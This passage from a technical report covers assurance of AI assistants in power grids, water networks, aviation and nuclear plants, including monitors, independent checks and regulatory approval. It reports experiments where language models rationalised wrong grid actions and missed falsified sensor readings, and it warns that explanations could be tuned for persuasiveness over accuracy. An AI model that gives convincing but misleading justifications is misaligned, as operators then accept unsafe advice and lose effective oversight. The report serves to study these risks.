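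The researchers added 600 MW to the demand reading for ten consecutive hours. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 MW, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. They repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini. None of the 30 explanations these models gave pointed out a discrepancy, questioned the reading or recommended checking it. In the tenth hour, the reading was 52,780 MW and true demand was 52,180 MW, but GPT-4o described the increase in generation as a routine response to rising demand.

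Even if the 30 explanations were independent, finding no warnings would only show that the warning rate for errors of this size was below about 10%, with 95% confidence. The explanations were not independent, because all three models explained the same ten hours. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also date from 2024, and newer models might do better.

Raval and colleagues caution that they tried only one size of error and did not compare the language models with a simple statistical detector. If such a detector would easily have caught the false readings, the language models should have noticed them too, but if it would also have missed them, the error may just have been too small to detect. The second possibility is plausible because the false reading in the tenth hour was 480 MW above the forecast, while the agent's average error in normal operation was already about 403 MW. Each explanation also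 covered a single hour, so the language models could not see a run of high readings.

The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the language model to concentrate on practical implications and "not the math". Raval and colleagues describe this experiment as free of prompt effects, but elsewhere acknowledge that the instruction discouraged numerical checks. They suggest asking the model explicitly whether a reading is consistent with recent ones, or giving it a second demand estimate from an independent source, but they tested neither.

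In another experiment, the researchers picked 20 cases for each language model in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction, although its own planning calculation ranked an opposite action higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini in 19. These explanations contained correct numbers but no criticism of the decision. However, the prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implied that there was a good reason. The researchers also had no record of exactly how they had selected the cases, so the 80% to 95% rate may not apply more widely. The actions changed generation by at most 5 MW on a grid of about 50,000 MW.

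### Leaks and sensor faults in water networks

Comparing each sensor with the others can detect false readings. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* both to raise alarms and to explain them. Their software predicts the pressure at each sensor from the readings of all the others, and raises an alarm if any prediction is too far from the measured value.

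The explanation is contrastive, which means that it compares what happened with an alternative. It answers the question "What would the readings have to be for there to be no alarm?" The software works this out in three steps:

1. It searches records from a fault-free period for readings that would not have triggered the alarm.
2. It selects the set that is closest to the current readings.
3. It displays the difference at each sensor on a map of the network.

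Artelt and colleagues call the result a fingerprint. A faulty sensor usually produces a large difference in one place, whereas a leak produces a wider pattern because it lowers the pressure at several sensors. A decision tree uses the fingerprint to label the event as a leak or a sensor fault. A second fingerprint shows what would have to change for it to get the other label.

The researchers tested the method in simulations of two networks. The smaller, Hanoi, had four pressure sensors, and they ran 204 leak scenarios and 52 sensor-fault scenarios on it. The larger, part of a benchmark network called L-Town, had 29 sensors. There, they trained the decision tree on one version of the network and tested it on another with different water demand and some closed valves. The test included 377 sensor faults but only 35 leaks.

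The baseline was a decision tree that used the prediction errors directly, without fingerprints. In the table, precision is the share of events with a given label that really were of that type, and recall is the share of events of that type that got the right label.

| | Fingerprints: precision | Fingerprints: recall | Baseline: precision | Baseline: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, leaks | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
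| Hanoi, sensor faults | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| L-Town, leaks | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| L-Town, small leaks | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| L-Town, sensor faults | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Fingerprints clearly help a decision tree distinguish leaks from sensor faults. Some of the advantage may be because the baseline used only the size of each error, while fingerprints also show its direction. Both approaches were almost perfect on L-Town with a different classifier, which labels each event by comparing it with the most similar earlier ones.

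The labels are also useful only if the alarm is genuine. For small leaks on L-Town, the reported detection rates imply that about 42% of alarms were false. The software would produce a fingerprint for each false alarm too, and an operator might take it for a real leak or sensor fault. The method can assign only these two labels, so it would have to label a failed pump as one or the other. Artelt and colleagues did not test the fingerprints with operators but call such testing an essential next step.

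### Evidence of safety or help in finding faults

A convincing explanation is very weak evidence that a recommendation is safe. Suppose a language model gives a convincing explanation for every right action and for 80% of wrong ones. An operator who was 90% confident in an action before reading the explanation should be about 92% confident afterwards. If the model does this for 95% of wrong actions, the operator's confidence should barely change.

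Explanations are more useful for finding faults. A fingerprint can direct a repair crew to a particular sensor. Interaction values can help developers check what the risk model has learned. For instance, developers can compare them with a power-flow calculation, which uses physics to work out the load on each line. If the calculation shows an overload only when a wind surge and an outage coincide, but the model's interaction value for the two is close to zero, the model has a defect. Agreement across many situations would be evidence for a subclaim that the model handles these combinations correctly. That evidence would come from the comparison with physics, so an assurance case would need to include the comparison as well as the explanations.

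An assurance case can also include a claim about the explanations themselves. Ward and Habli's *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* offers a reusable argument for such a claim. Engineers can test a claim that the explanations are faithful by checking whether the explanations help people predict what the model will do. For the grid assistant, assessors could review past situations with the model's predictions, then estimate the risk the model would predict after a stated change, such as returning a line to service. Half of them would also see the explanations. Engineers would rerun the model to get the correct answers. In the wind example, someone who relied on the score of 0.275 would expect the risk to fall to 0.325 and be wrong by 0.225, while someone who also knew the interaction could correctly predict 0.10. Some of the changes should involve two inputs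 at once, because changing one at a time can miss interactions.

The group without explanations is essential because people may predict just as well from the inputs alone. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools that interpret a language model's internal activity. AI agents with the tools were no better at predicting how the model would respond to an edited prompt than agents that only read the transcript.

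Even a faithful explanation can be based on a false reading, as on the German grid, so engineers also need to test how the whole system responds to bad data. They could add errors of different sizes to some readings, leave others unaltered to measure false alarms, and compare how well the explanations and a simple detector reveal the errors. If the detector catches errors that the explanations don't reveal, the operator's screen should show its warning next to the explanation.

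## Human and AI decisions in the control rooms studied by AI4REALNET

Interaction-aware explainability can also mean explanation suited to how an AI and its operator work together. AI4REALNET, a European research project, studies this in power grids, railways and air traffic management. According to Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, the project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, outline what effective interaction requires in the three sectors.

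The grid operators RTE (France) and TenneT (the Netherlands), the German and Swiss railways and the air traffic organisation NAV Portugal helped define the use cases. Mussi and colleagues found that operators in all three sectors choose among a very large number of possible actions, with little time, uncertain forecasts and conflicting objectives.

### How the operator and the AI reach a decision

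*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes two decision processes, one human and one AI, that meet at the operator's screen. Operators monitor the network and interpret what they see using four mental models: of the network, of the AI, of their own strengths and weaknesses, and of how colleagues' decisions affect one another. An operator may, for example, know the network well but not know how the AI performs when two lines are out.

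The AI assesses the current situation, anticipates events, recommends actions and learns from the operator's feedback. Other functions monitor the AI's behaviour and check compliance with regulations. The framework also requires auditability, estimates of uncertainty and transparency towards the operator. The framework's design therefore includes risk prediction, monitoring, audit and explanation, but no method for combining their results into one judgement.

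The screen can support the operator's thinking in four ways. The grid examples are invented.

- **Transparency** makes the assistance understandable. The assistant might show which line it expects to overload and when.
- **Exploration** lets operators investigate for themselves. They might enter their own switching plan and compare it with the assistant's.
- **Animation** prompts operators to think or contribute. The assistant might ask whether a plan it has never suggested before fits what they know about the substation.
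- **Mirroring** shows operators patterns in their own decisions, for example that they reject most plans involving a particular substation.

Mussi and colleagues classify these kinds of support differently, treating transparency as the general aim and listing five ways to provide it: explanation, exploration, animation, mirroring and an intuitive interface. In both classifications, explaining a recommendation is only one of several kinds of support.

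### Advice, joint control and autonomy

Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish three modes of joint work.

| Mode | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | Directs attention, combines information and may suggest options | Carries out every action |
| Joint decision-making | Observes, decides and acts | Also observes, decides and acts |
| Full AI-based control | Runs simple functions autonomously | Combines these functions to do a task, and takes over in more detail after a fault |

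Joint decision-making needs two-way communication about what the operator and the AI are each doing, and a rule for resolving conflicts between them. If the grid assistant opened a breaker while the operator was relying on that breaker to stay closed, each decision could be reasonable on its own, but together they could overload a line. A grid company could give the operator's commands priority, but that would help only if the operator learned of the assistant's action in time to reverse it.

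The use cases cover much of this range. In air traffic management, one version of the AI only recommends how to divide the airspace into sectors. Under "management by consent", it acts once a supervisor approves, and under full automation the supervisor can only revise the plan afterwards. In the most automated railway version, the AI reschedules trains by itself while supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. Mussi and colleagues note that regulations increasingly require human oversight, but that it is still unclear how far people can exercise it in practice.

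### One overload at TenneT

TenneT already uses an AI-based tool, GridOptions, in a control room. Up to 24 hours ahead, it proposes ways to prevent congestion (power flows that approach or exceed the network's limits). It offers several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that operators are less likely to rely too much or too little on a tool that does this than on one that gives a single recommendation they can only accept or reject.

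For Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis, the author observed eight TenneT operators during two half-shifts and followed one real overload:

1. The load on one branch of the network rose to 110%. The operator did not intervene yet, but looked for nearby equipment that could provide relief.
2. He checked the forecast, which showed no congestion there, and began to think about possible causes.
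3. The load reached 120% and alarms confirmed that it had crossed a threshold. He decided to act immediately.
4. He devised two ways to reroute the power and tested both in simulations. Neither solved the problem.

This operator saw the risk first as a load figure and then as an alarm. He learned of uncertainty only indirectly, when the forecast disagreed with the measurements. TenneT's forecasts do not indicate why a problem occurs, so the forecast gave him no explanation. They also run only every one to three hours, so operators often have to search several systems to find out what has changed.

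Koster proposes a different sequence for urgent cases. The AI detects an equipment failure and conveys how urgent it is. The operator then limits the AI's search for options, for example to one region and less than five minutes of computing time. The AI returns several options with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses one. Koster derived this design from the observations and existing theory, so it does not show that operators would decide faster or better.

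According to Bessa, AI4REALNET's open-source assistant, AINETUS, would give operators notifications about risks, estimates of uncertainty, suggested actions and predictions of when an AI agent is about to fail. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* adds that one use case includes alerting the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy. That warning could matter more than an explanation of the suggested action, because the operator would know when to stop relying on the AI. GridOptions lacked estimates of its uncertainty and reliability when Leyli-abadi and colleagues assessed it.

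GridOptions only advises, so TenneT's operators can overrule it by ignoring it. Their power over electricity producers depends on the state of the grid. In the alert state, operators ask producers to reduce output and can pay for reductions if producers refuse. In an emergency, they can order a reduction without consent. An assistant that recommends reducing a power plant's output therefore has to take the grid's state into account, because the same advice may lead to a long negotiation in the alert state and an immediate order in an emergency.

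### Co-explainers and the time to decide

In *Co-Explainers*, Herrera, García and colleagues (2026) argue that a single fixed explanation is poorly suited to joint work. They propose "co-explainers", AI systems that adjust their explanations through dialogue and according to the user's role. The process has four stages: explain, feedback, update and govern.

Suppose the grid assistant explains that rising wind generation will overload a line. The operator replies that the wind farm is closed for maintenance, and the assistant revises its explanation. The governance stage could then send the logged exchange to an engineer to find out why the assistant had outdated information. A regulator investigating the same event would get an explanation with more detail about data sources and model versions than the operator received.

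Herrera and colleagues present a position paper with no empirical evaluation. They claim that co-explainers make harms easier to detect and decisions easier to contest, but not that co-explainers prevent harm by themselves.

One objection is that operators have no time for a dialogue in an emergency, and Koster's observations support it. During an overload, operators concentrated entirely on the immediate problem and sometimes watched only the bar charts of line loading. Information about longer-term issues was counterproductive then. Operators explored other systems only when they had nothing more urgent to do.

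Mussi and colleagues describe a way to calculate how much time there is. Every action has a last time to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action takes

In the earlier example, a line would overheat in 12 minutes, and approval and switching took seven, so the operator had to decide within the first five. Understanding the alarm alone took six. An explanation that cut this to four minutes would leave time to decide. A dialogue that added two minutes would delay the decision further, even if every answer were correct.

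Dialogue fits better into planning. Koster considers the hours before an expected overload the best time for people and AI to work together, because forecasts are fairly reliable by then and many options remain open. Operators could question a plan in the morning, then see only a one-line reminder of its limits in the afternoon. This would not have helped with the overload Koster followed, because the forecast missed it.

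The update stage also creates a problem for assurance because, if the assistant learns which explanations operators accept, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Developers would need to reward explanations that lead operators to the right decision, which means finding out later what the right decision was.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) studied unfamiliar cases and interactive explanations. Its three tasks involved predicting reoffending and guessing professions from short biographies. Participants found the AI's help more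 useful when the explanations were interactive, but their decisions improved little, and the interaction may have reinforced their existing biases.

Neither experiment used control-room staff. Operators know their network far better than online participants know a stranger's chance of reoffending, so they might spot more errors. But they also work under more time pressure and may see hundreds of good recommendations before a bad one, which could make them less alert.

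More recent work has involved air traffic controllers and their instructors. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes tests in simulated remote towers of how controllers interact with explainable AI and whether they trust it. Measuring trust is not enough, because controllers could trust a system more and catch fewer of its errors. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) have expert instructors assess AI agents using a regulator-certified simulator curriculum for trainee controllers. This is a realistic test of the AI's own competence, but an agent could pass it and still mislead a controller on the rare occasions when it was wrong.

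The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion of an experiment on explanations. Suppose the grid assistant gives operators 1,000 recommendations, 10 of which are unsafe.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe recommendations accepted | 792 of 990 | 891 of 990 |
| Unsafe recommendations accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Correct responses overall | 79.8% | 89.5% |

The explanations raise the share of correct responses by almost 10 percentage points, but operators also carry out 50% more unsafe actions. Researchers who reported only overall accuracy would recommend the explanations. A grid company would have to weigh two more unsafe actions against 99 more safe recommendations accepted, and its decision would depend on the harm each unsafe action could cause. Researchers therefore need to report the acceptance rates for safe and unsafe recommendations separately.

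### What AI4REALNET has evaluated so far

According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, all the project's results will come from two validation campaigns in realistic digital environments. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, published on the European Commission's research database CORDIS, covers the year to September 2025 and describes an evaluation with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. Software agents simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures to test how well the AI withstands them and recovers. Protocols for human participants measure workload, trust and user experience.

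The tests use three open-source simulators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Bessa reported in February 2026 that the partners had developed and tested the individual components and planned to integrate them at RTE in April.

The project does not appear to have published results from these trials with operators, or to have reported the number of participants, a comparison of decisions with and without the assistant, or any measurement of safety outcomes. LF Energy, an open-source organisation working with the project, says the tools are meant to extend operators' judgement, but whether they do so has not been tested publicly.

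Measurements of workload and trust would be useful, but they would not show whether AINETUS makes a grid safer. To find out, researchers would need to count overloads or other limit violations in the same simulated situations with the assistant, without it, and with it giving deliberately wrong advice. Koster's study cannot show this either, because it covered the equivalent of one working day in one control room and aimed to understand the work, not to measure the effect of an AI tool.

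### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose tests show that the grid assistant recommends an unsafe action in 1.19% of situations, and that operators working alone choose one in 2.45%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.03% of situations (0.0119 × 0.0245). Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from zero to 1.19%, by the Fréchet bounds.

The errors are likely to coincide because some situations are hard for everyone. The same averages could come from this mixture, in which the errors are independent within each column:

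| | Ordinary situations (95%) | Hard situations (5%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends an unsafe action | 0.2% | 20% | 1.19% |
| Operator alone would choose an unsafe action | 1% | 30% | 2.45% |
| Both are wrong | 0.002% | 6% | 0.30% |

The operator and the assistant are now wrong at the same time ten times as often as the simple multiplication gives, even though the operator has not yet seen the assistant's advice. Shared data can make their errors more dependent. For example, the false demand readings on the German grid could have misled an operator as well as the language models.

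The advice also changes the operator's behaviour. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator who trusts the AI too much during a grid emergency and fails to intervene manually when necessary, which could lead to cascading failures. If operators accept 5% of the unsafe recommendations they see in ordinary situations and 60% in hard ones, unsafe advice leads to an unsafe action in 0.61% of all situations.

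Operators can also reject good advice and do something unsafe instead. If that happened in 0.2% of the cases where the advice was safe, the total would rise by 0.20 percentage points to 0.81%. That is lower than for the assistant alone (1.19%) or the operator alone (2.45%), but about 28 times the figure from multiplying their error rates. If tired operators accepted 95% of the unsafe recommendations in hard situations, the total would be 1.16%, and the operator's check would make almost no difference.

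Simulator trials can measure the combined rate directly, but at the assistant's usual error rate, researchers would need about 8,400 recommendations to observe 100 unsafe ones. They could plant more errors, but if one in five recommendations were wrong, operators would probably check the advice more carefully than they would in service. To measure this effect, researchers could vary the share of planted errors and see whether operators accept a larger share of them when they are rarer.

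## How aviation and nuclear regulators approve AI

In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator has to accept the evidence for a safety-related system, such as results from simulator trials, before the system enters service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has spent several years working out what evidence it will want for AI. It publishes its thinking in non-binding concept papers, which let manufacturers and air traffic organisations prepare for later rules.

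### Authority and criticality

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) ranks AI by its authority over decisions and actions. EASA (2026) also describes a Level 0 in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The grid examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Division of work | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Cleans sensor readings for an archive |
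| 1A | The AI adds to what a person perceives | Highlights heavily loaded lines |
| 1B | The AI helps a person choose, and the person carries out every action | Recommends opening a breaker |
| 2A and 2B | The AI can select and carry out actions, and a person oversees it and can override it at any time | Opens the breaker while the operator watches |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely | Runs a substation and alerts a distant control room |
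| 3B | The AI decides and acts without supervision | Runs the substation alone |

The grid assistant is Level 1B, which shows who is in charge but not how much harm a failure could do. EASA addresses harm separately through assurance levels. For aircraft equipment, these start at A for the most critical functions, and more critical functions need more evidence.

Issue 02 excludes levels A and B for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, EASA would at first accept only level D. EASA explains that there is little operating experience with the guidance, and that developers do not yet have an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

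This cap applies however well the AI performs in tests. Suppose a regulator with the same policy put the grid assistant in one of the top two levels because its bad advice could black out a region. The company would then have to give the assistant a less critical job.

### EASA's four building blocks

Every applicant must complete a trustworthiness analysis, which describes the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. Three technical blocks follow: AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. Their depth depends on the AI's level and criticality.

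AI assurance includes learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Because developers cannot trace a learned model's behaviour back to requirements, they must show that their data are correct, complete and representative. They must also show that the model performs well enough on unseen data and stays reliable under all foreseeable conditions.

The human factors block covers cooperation between people and AI, including explanations for pilots and controllers. EASA wants these explanations to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail at the right time. Its 2026 paper says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations.

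Safety risk mitigation deals with the risk that remains because nobody can fully understand the AI's inner workings. The four blocks roughly match the four parts of assurance in this report.

| Part | Where EASA covers it |
|---|---|
| Predictive risk model | Safety assessment within the trustworthiness analysis |
| Runtime monitor | Safety risk mitigation, and data recording for continuous safety monitoring |
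| Audit records | Data recording for accident investigation, configuration control, and explanations for engineers and investigators |
| Explanation | Explanations for the people operating the system |

Risk prediction is the loosest match. Before approval, a safety assessment estimates what a failure could lead to, whereas ReSonAte recalculates the chance of an accident whenever conditions change. Explanation appears in two places because EASA treats engineers and pilots as separate audiences. Engineers want to know how inputs cause outputs and where the model performs badly, so they could use interaction values. Pilots need a much shorter explanation.

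Monitoring depends on a precise description of the operating domain. EASA asks for one description for the whole system and a more detailed one for the AI component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to write these descriptions and proposes a table format. If such a table for the grid assistant allowed temperatures up to 40°C and up to one line out of service, it would also allow a line outage at 40°C, a combination engineers may never have tested.

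### Drafts, special conditions and first systems

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the group that helped draft it included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing, Thales and Amazon. The comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

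EASA opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept papers for comment from June to 12 August (EASA, 2026). It would extend them to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft, describes two ideas that would matter well beyond aviation. One is delegated oversight, in which an independent system takes over the watching that a person would otherwise do. The other is a "net safety benefit". If an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, its required assurance level could drop by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

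The second idea corrects an imbalance, because certifiers have traditionally counted the harm from a system's failures and ignored the accidents it prevents. But an average can hide how the harm is distributed. Suppose the grid assistant prevented 30 brief overloads a year on ordinary days and caused one extra overload during each heatwave. Counting overloads would show a large net benefit, even though the extra ones came when the grid had the least capacity to absorb them.

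Until binding rules exist, EASA is applying its concept papers to individual projects through special conditions, according to an EASA document on its AI plans. Special conditions are extra requirements for a product with features that existing rules don't cover. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the framework would allow certification of a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). EASA's September 2026 paper lists consultations, guidance and research among the agency's recent work, but no certified AI system.

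Some systems have gone through stages that come before certification. Inside Unmanned Systems' *EASA Discusses Autonomous Operations in New Artificial Intelligence Paper* describes an experimental Boeing system that taxies an aircraft automatically and lets the crew override it. EASA examined the system with Boeing under an innovation partnership contract, which falls well short of certification. AVweb describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant that compares options and identifies uncertainty while the pilot decides. It was a finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference, but attendees voted for the winners, so being a finalist is not evidence that it is safe.

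The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for aviation equipment, and the engineering organisation SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main product, ED-324 (also numbered ARP6983), gives guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft and ground equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. An August 2025 presentation, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and no notice of publication appears to have followed.

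A EUROCAE work list targets December 2026 for separate reports on human factors and information security, and June 2027 for one on reinforcement learning. Manufacturers may therefore get a standard for building a model before the committee reports on how people will work with it.

### What a nuclear safety case can claim for AI

Britain's nuclear industry has used safety cases for longer than any other industry. It adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The regulator sets the goals, and the operator has to argue that its design meets them.

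Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in 2024. The principles advise developers to start from existing safety and security engineering, and to consider both the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the AI has. A research report on the website of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly recommends analysing the whole system before looking for hazards in the AI component, because testing is of limited use on a black box whose required behaviour nobody has fully specified. The report also warns that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose the AI's faults as they emerge. This role is demanding, since people in the experiments on explanations often accepted wrong advice.

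The evidence for a component limits what a safety case can claim for it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that if engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another has to compensate, such as a guard that they can assure strongly. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI developers who respond to a weakness in a model only by adjusting the same model, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

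Nuclear plants already have protection systems that check whether pressure, temperature, flow and neutron flux stay within a protection envelope, a set of limits inside which the plant is safe. These systems do not need a detailed picture of the reactor core. The check is the same whether a person, a conventional controller or an AI pushed the plant outside the limits.

A separate protection system reduces the evidence needed about the AI itself. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI controller pushes a plant outside its operating envelope once a year, and the protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous event happens once in 10,000 years on average. For the AI, the safety case then has to show only that it causes no more than one demand a year, and three years without a demand would support that with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of once in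 10,000 years from the AI's record alone would take about 30,000 years without a failure.

Most of the claim therefore depends on the protection system being separate from the AI. If the two shared a sensor, and 1% of the AI's errors came from a sensor fault that also disabled the protection system, dangerous events would happen about once in 100 years. Under the wider principle of defence in depth, engineers build several layers of protection so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

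A separate protection system cannot compensate for every kind of AI error. It can catch a controller that raises the pressure too far, because it measures pressure. But if an AI that reads inspection images misses a crack in a pipe, the pressure stays normal until the pipe fails, so the safety case would need a different second layer, such as a person or another inspection method examining the same pipe.

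A grid cannot simply shut down as a reactor can, so a guard for the grid assistant should act earlier and check each proposed switching action before anyone carries it out.

### How component evidence fits into a whole-system case

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It assesses software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, because the hazards arise from the system around the software. Similarly, the safety of a model that predicts line loads accurately can't be assessed until someone specifies which grid it will serve and how operators will use its predictions.

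Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, offer a structure for making that connection. Their BIG argument is "balanced" between safety and other ethical concerns, "integrates" social and technical evidence, and is "grounded" in established safety practice. It consists of four linked arguments, which for the grid assistant might look like this:

- The ethics argument asks whether the people affected could accept the trade-offs. If the assistant protected the network by repeatedly cutting off the same district, it might be safe overall and still unfair.
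- The system safety argument covers the control room, including hazards, monitoring, backup and human oversight.
- An argument for a purpose-specific model covers the risk model, with its training data, test data and safety requirements.
- An argument for a general-purpose model covers the language model that writes the explanations, with evidence from capability tests, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.

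The assurance depends mostly on how the arguments are linked. Suppose the risk model detects 99% of coming overloads. The system argument has to establish whether that is enough, which depends on what happens when the model misses one. It may be enough if an independent calculation catches most of the missed overloads, but it probably isn't if they are mainly double outages, when operators most need help. The requirement for the model should come from this analysis, and a change in the control room can make the same detection rate inadequate.

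Habli and colleagues illustrate the structure with examples from several fields, including AI that recommends treatment for sepsis. They acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Industries have adopted them, often after a disaster, because they seem sensible. A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found that a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety.

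### An illustrative approval for the grid assistant

In this example, the grid assistant goes through a comparable approval. The regulator, its demands and all the figures are invented. The steps draw on Bloomfield and Rushby's outline of critical-system engineering and on the questions EASA suggests authorities ask applicants.

The company first defines the intended use. The assistant will advise trained operators in one control room on switching actions that relieve overloads. It may be used when no more than one major line is out of service and readings are less than a minute old. It must not be used to restore supply after a blackout, and it has no connection that could operate a breaker.

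Hazard analysis comes next. The hazards include operators following unsafe advice, advice that arrives too late or is based on old readings, and operators losing the skill to manage without the assistant. The grid company's analysts also look for single faults, and they find that one current sensor supplies both the assistant and its monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all accidents of modern aircraft that involved such systems to mistakes in hazard analysis or in the requirements that follow from it, and none to failures in verifying the software. Their example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor.

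It therefore adds an independent check, which uses physics and other sensors to calculate the line loads that each recommendation would produce. The target is the one from the original assurance case, no more than one overload per 100,000 recommendations. The company proposes to meet it like this:

overload rate = unsafe recommendations × share the check misses × share operators accept

0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.00001

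The regulator objects to the last factor. In the company's trials, operators accepted 40 of 100 unsafe recommendations, which supports an upper limit of just under 50%. But those operators were not shown results from an independent check. In service, operators would see that the check had passed a recommendation, and might accept every unsafe one it passed. If they did, the rate would be two per 100,000, twice the target.

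The company could repeat the trials with the check switched on. It decides instead to improve the check until it misses no more than 1% of unsafe recommendations, so that it can meet the target even if operators reject nothing. This needs evidence for two limits:

- 2,995 independent recommendations, all safe, support a rate of unsafe advice below 1 in 1,000.
- 299 independent unsafe recommendations, all caught by the check, support a miss rate below 1%.

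Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The assistant would have to make about 300,000 recommendations to produce 299 unsafe ones naturally, so engineers have to construct most of them. They then have to show that the constructed errors resemble the assistant's real ones, because a check that catches crude mistakes may miss subtle ones.

The regulator also wants a comparison with current practice. Under a notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025), applicants must consider existing performance targets where AI supplements or replaces human decisions, and showing performance at least equivalent to those targets may be enough. The grid company has operators handle the same simulated afternoons without the assistant, to confirm that the assistant does not make their results worse.

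Independent reviewers then examine the case. They rebuild a sample of recommendations from the logs, repeat the sensor faults and question operators. They discover that the assistant and the independent check read the network layout from the same file. If that file is not updated after a substation is rebuilt, the assistant could make an unsafe recommendation and the check could miss it. The 299 tests all used a correct file, so they could not have revealed this. The regulator withholds approval until the check has its own source for the layout and the company has repeated the relevant tests.

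Approval comes with conditions. For the first three months, the assistant runs in shadow operation, producing recommendations that operators don't see. After that, operators may use it only while the independent check is working. The company has to switch the assistant off when a second major line fails, hold monthly drills without it, and report every unsafe recommendation, including those the check caught. If there are more unsafe recommendations than expected, the regulator can suspend the approval.

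The regulator also settles in advance which changes need its consent.

| Change | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake on the screen | Record it |
| Retraining the risk model on the same kind of data | Repeat the model tests and send in the results before use |
| Replacing the independent check or its data source | Apply for approval of the change, with new fault tests |
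| Using the assistant during double outages | Apply to extend the operating domain, with separate evidence for double outages |
| Letting the assistant operate breakers | Make a new application, starting with the hazard analysis |

The last change would move the assistant from Level 1 to Level 2. Even if the model stayed the same, the operator would no longer carry out each action, so the earlier trials of how people respond to its advice would cover only part of the new system.

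### Whether regulators accept one confidence score

Neither EASA nor ONR appears to accept a single combined confidence score as grounds for approval. EASA defines learning assurance as showing "at an adequate level of confidence" that developers have corrected the errors in the learning process. But it does not quantify "adequate", and its framework has no step that combines the results of the four blocks.

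EASA has not stated an objection to scores, so its reasons have to be inferred from the design of its framework. The trustworthiness analysis is always compulsory, and an excellent explanation cannot make up for a missing safety assessment. The cap on criticality applies whatever the other results are. EASA also says that its themes are most useful when authorities consider them together instead of as separate checklists. Authorities must then judge how the themes affect one another, and an average score would discard that information.

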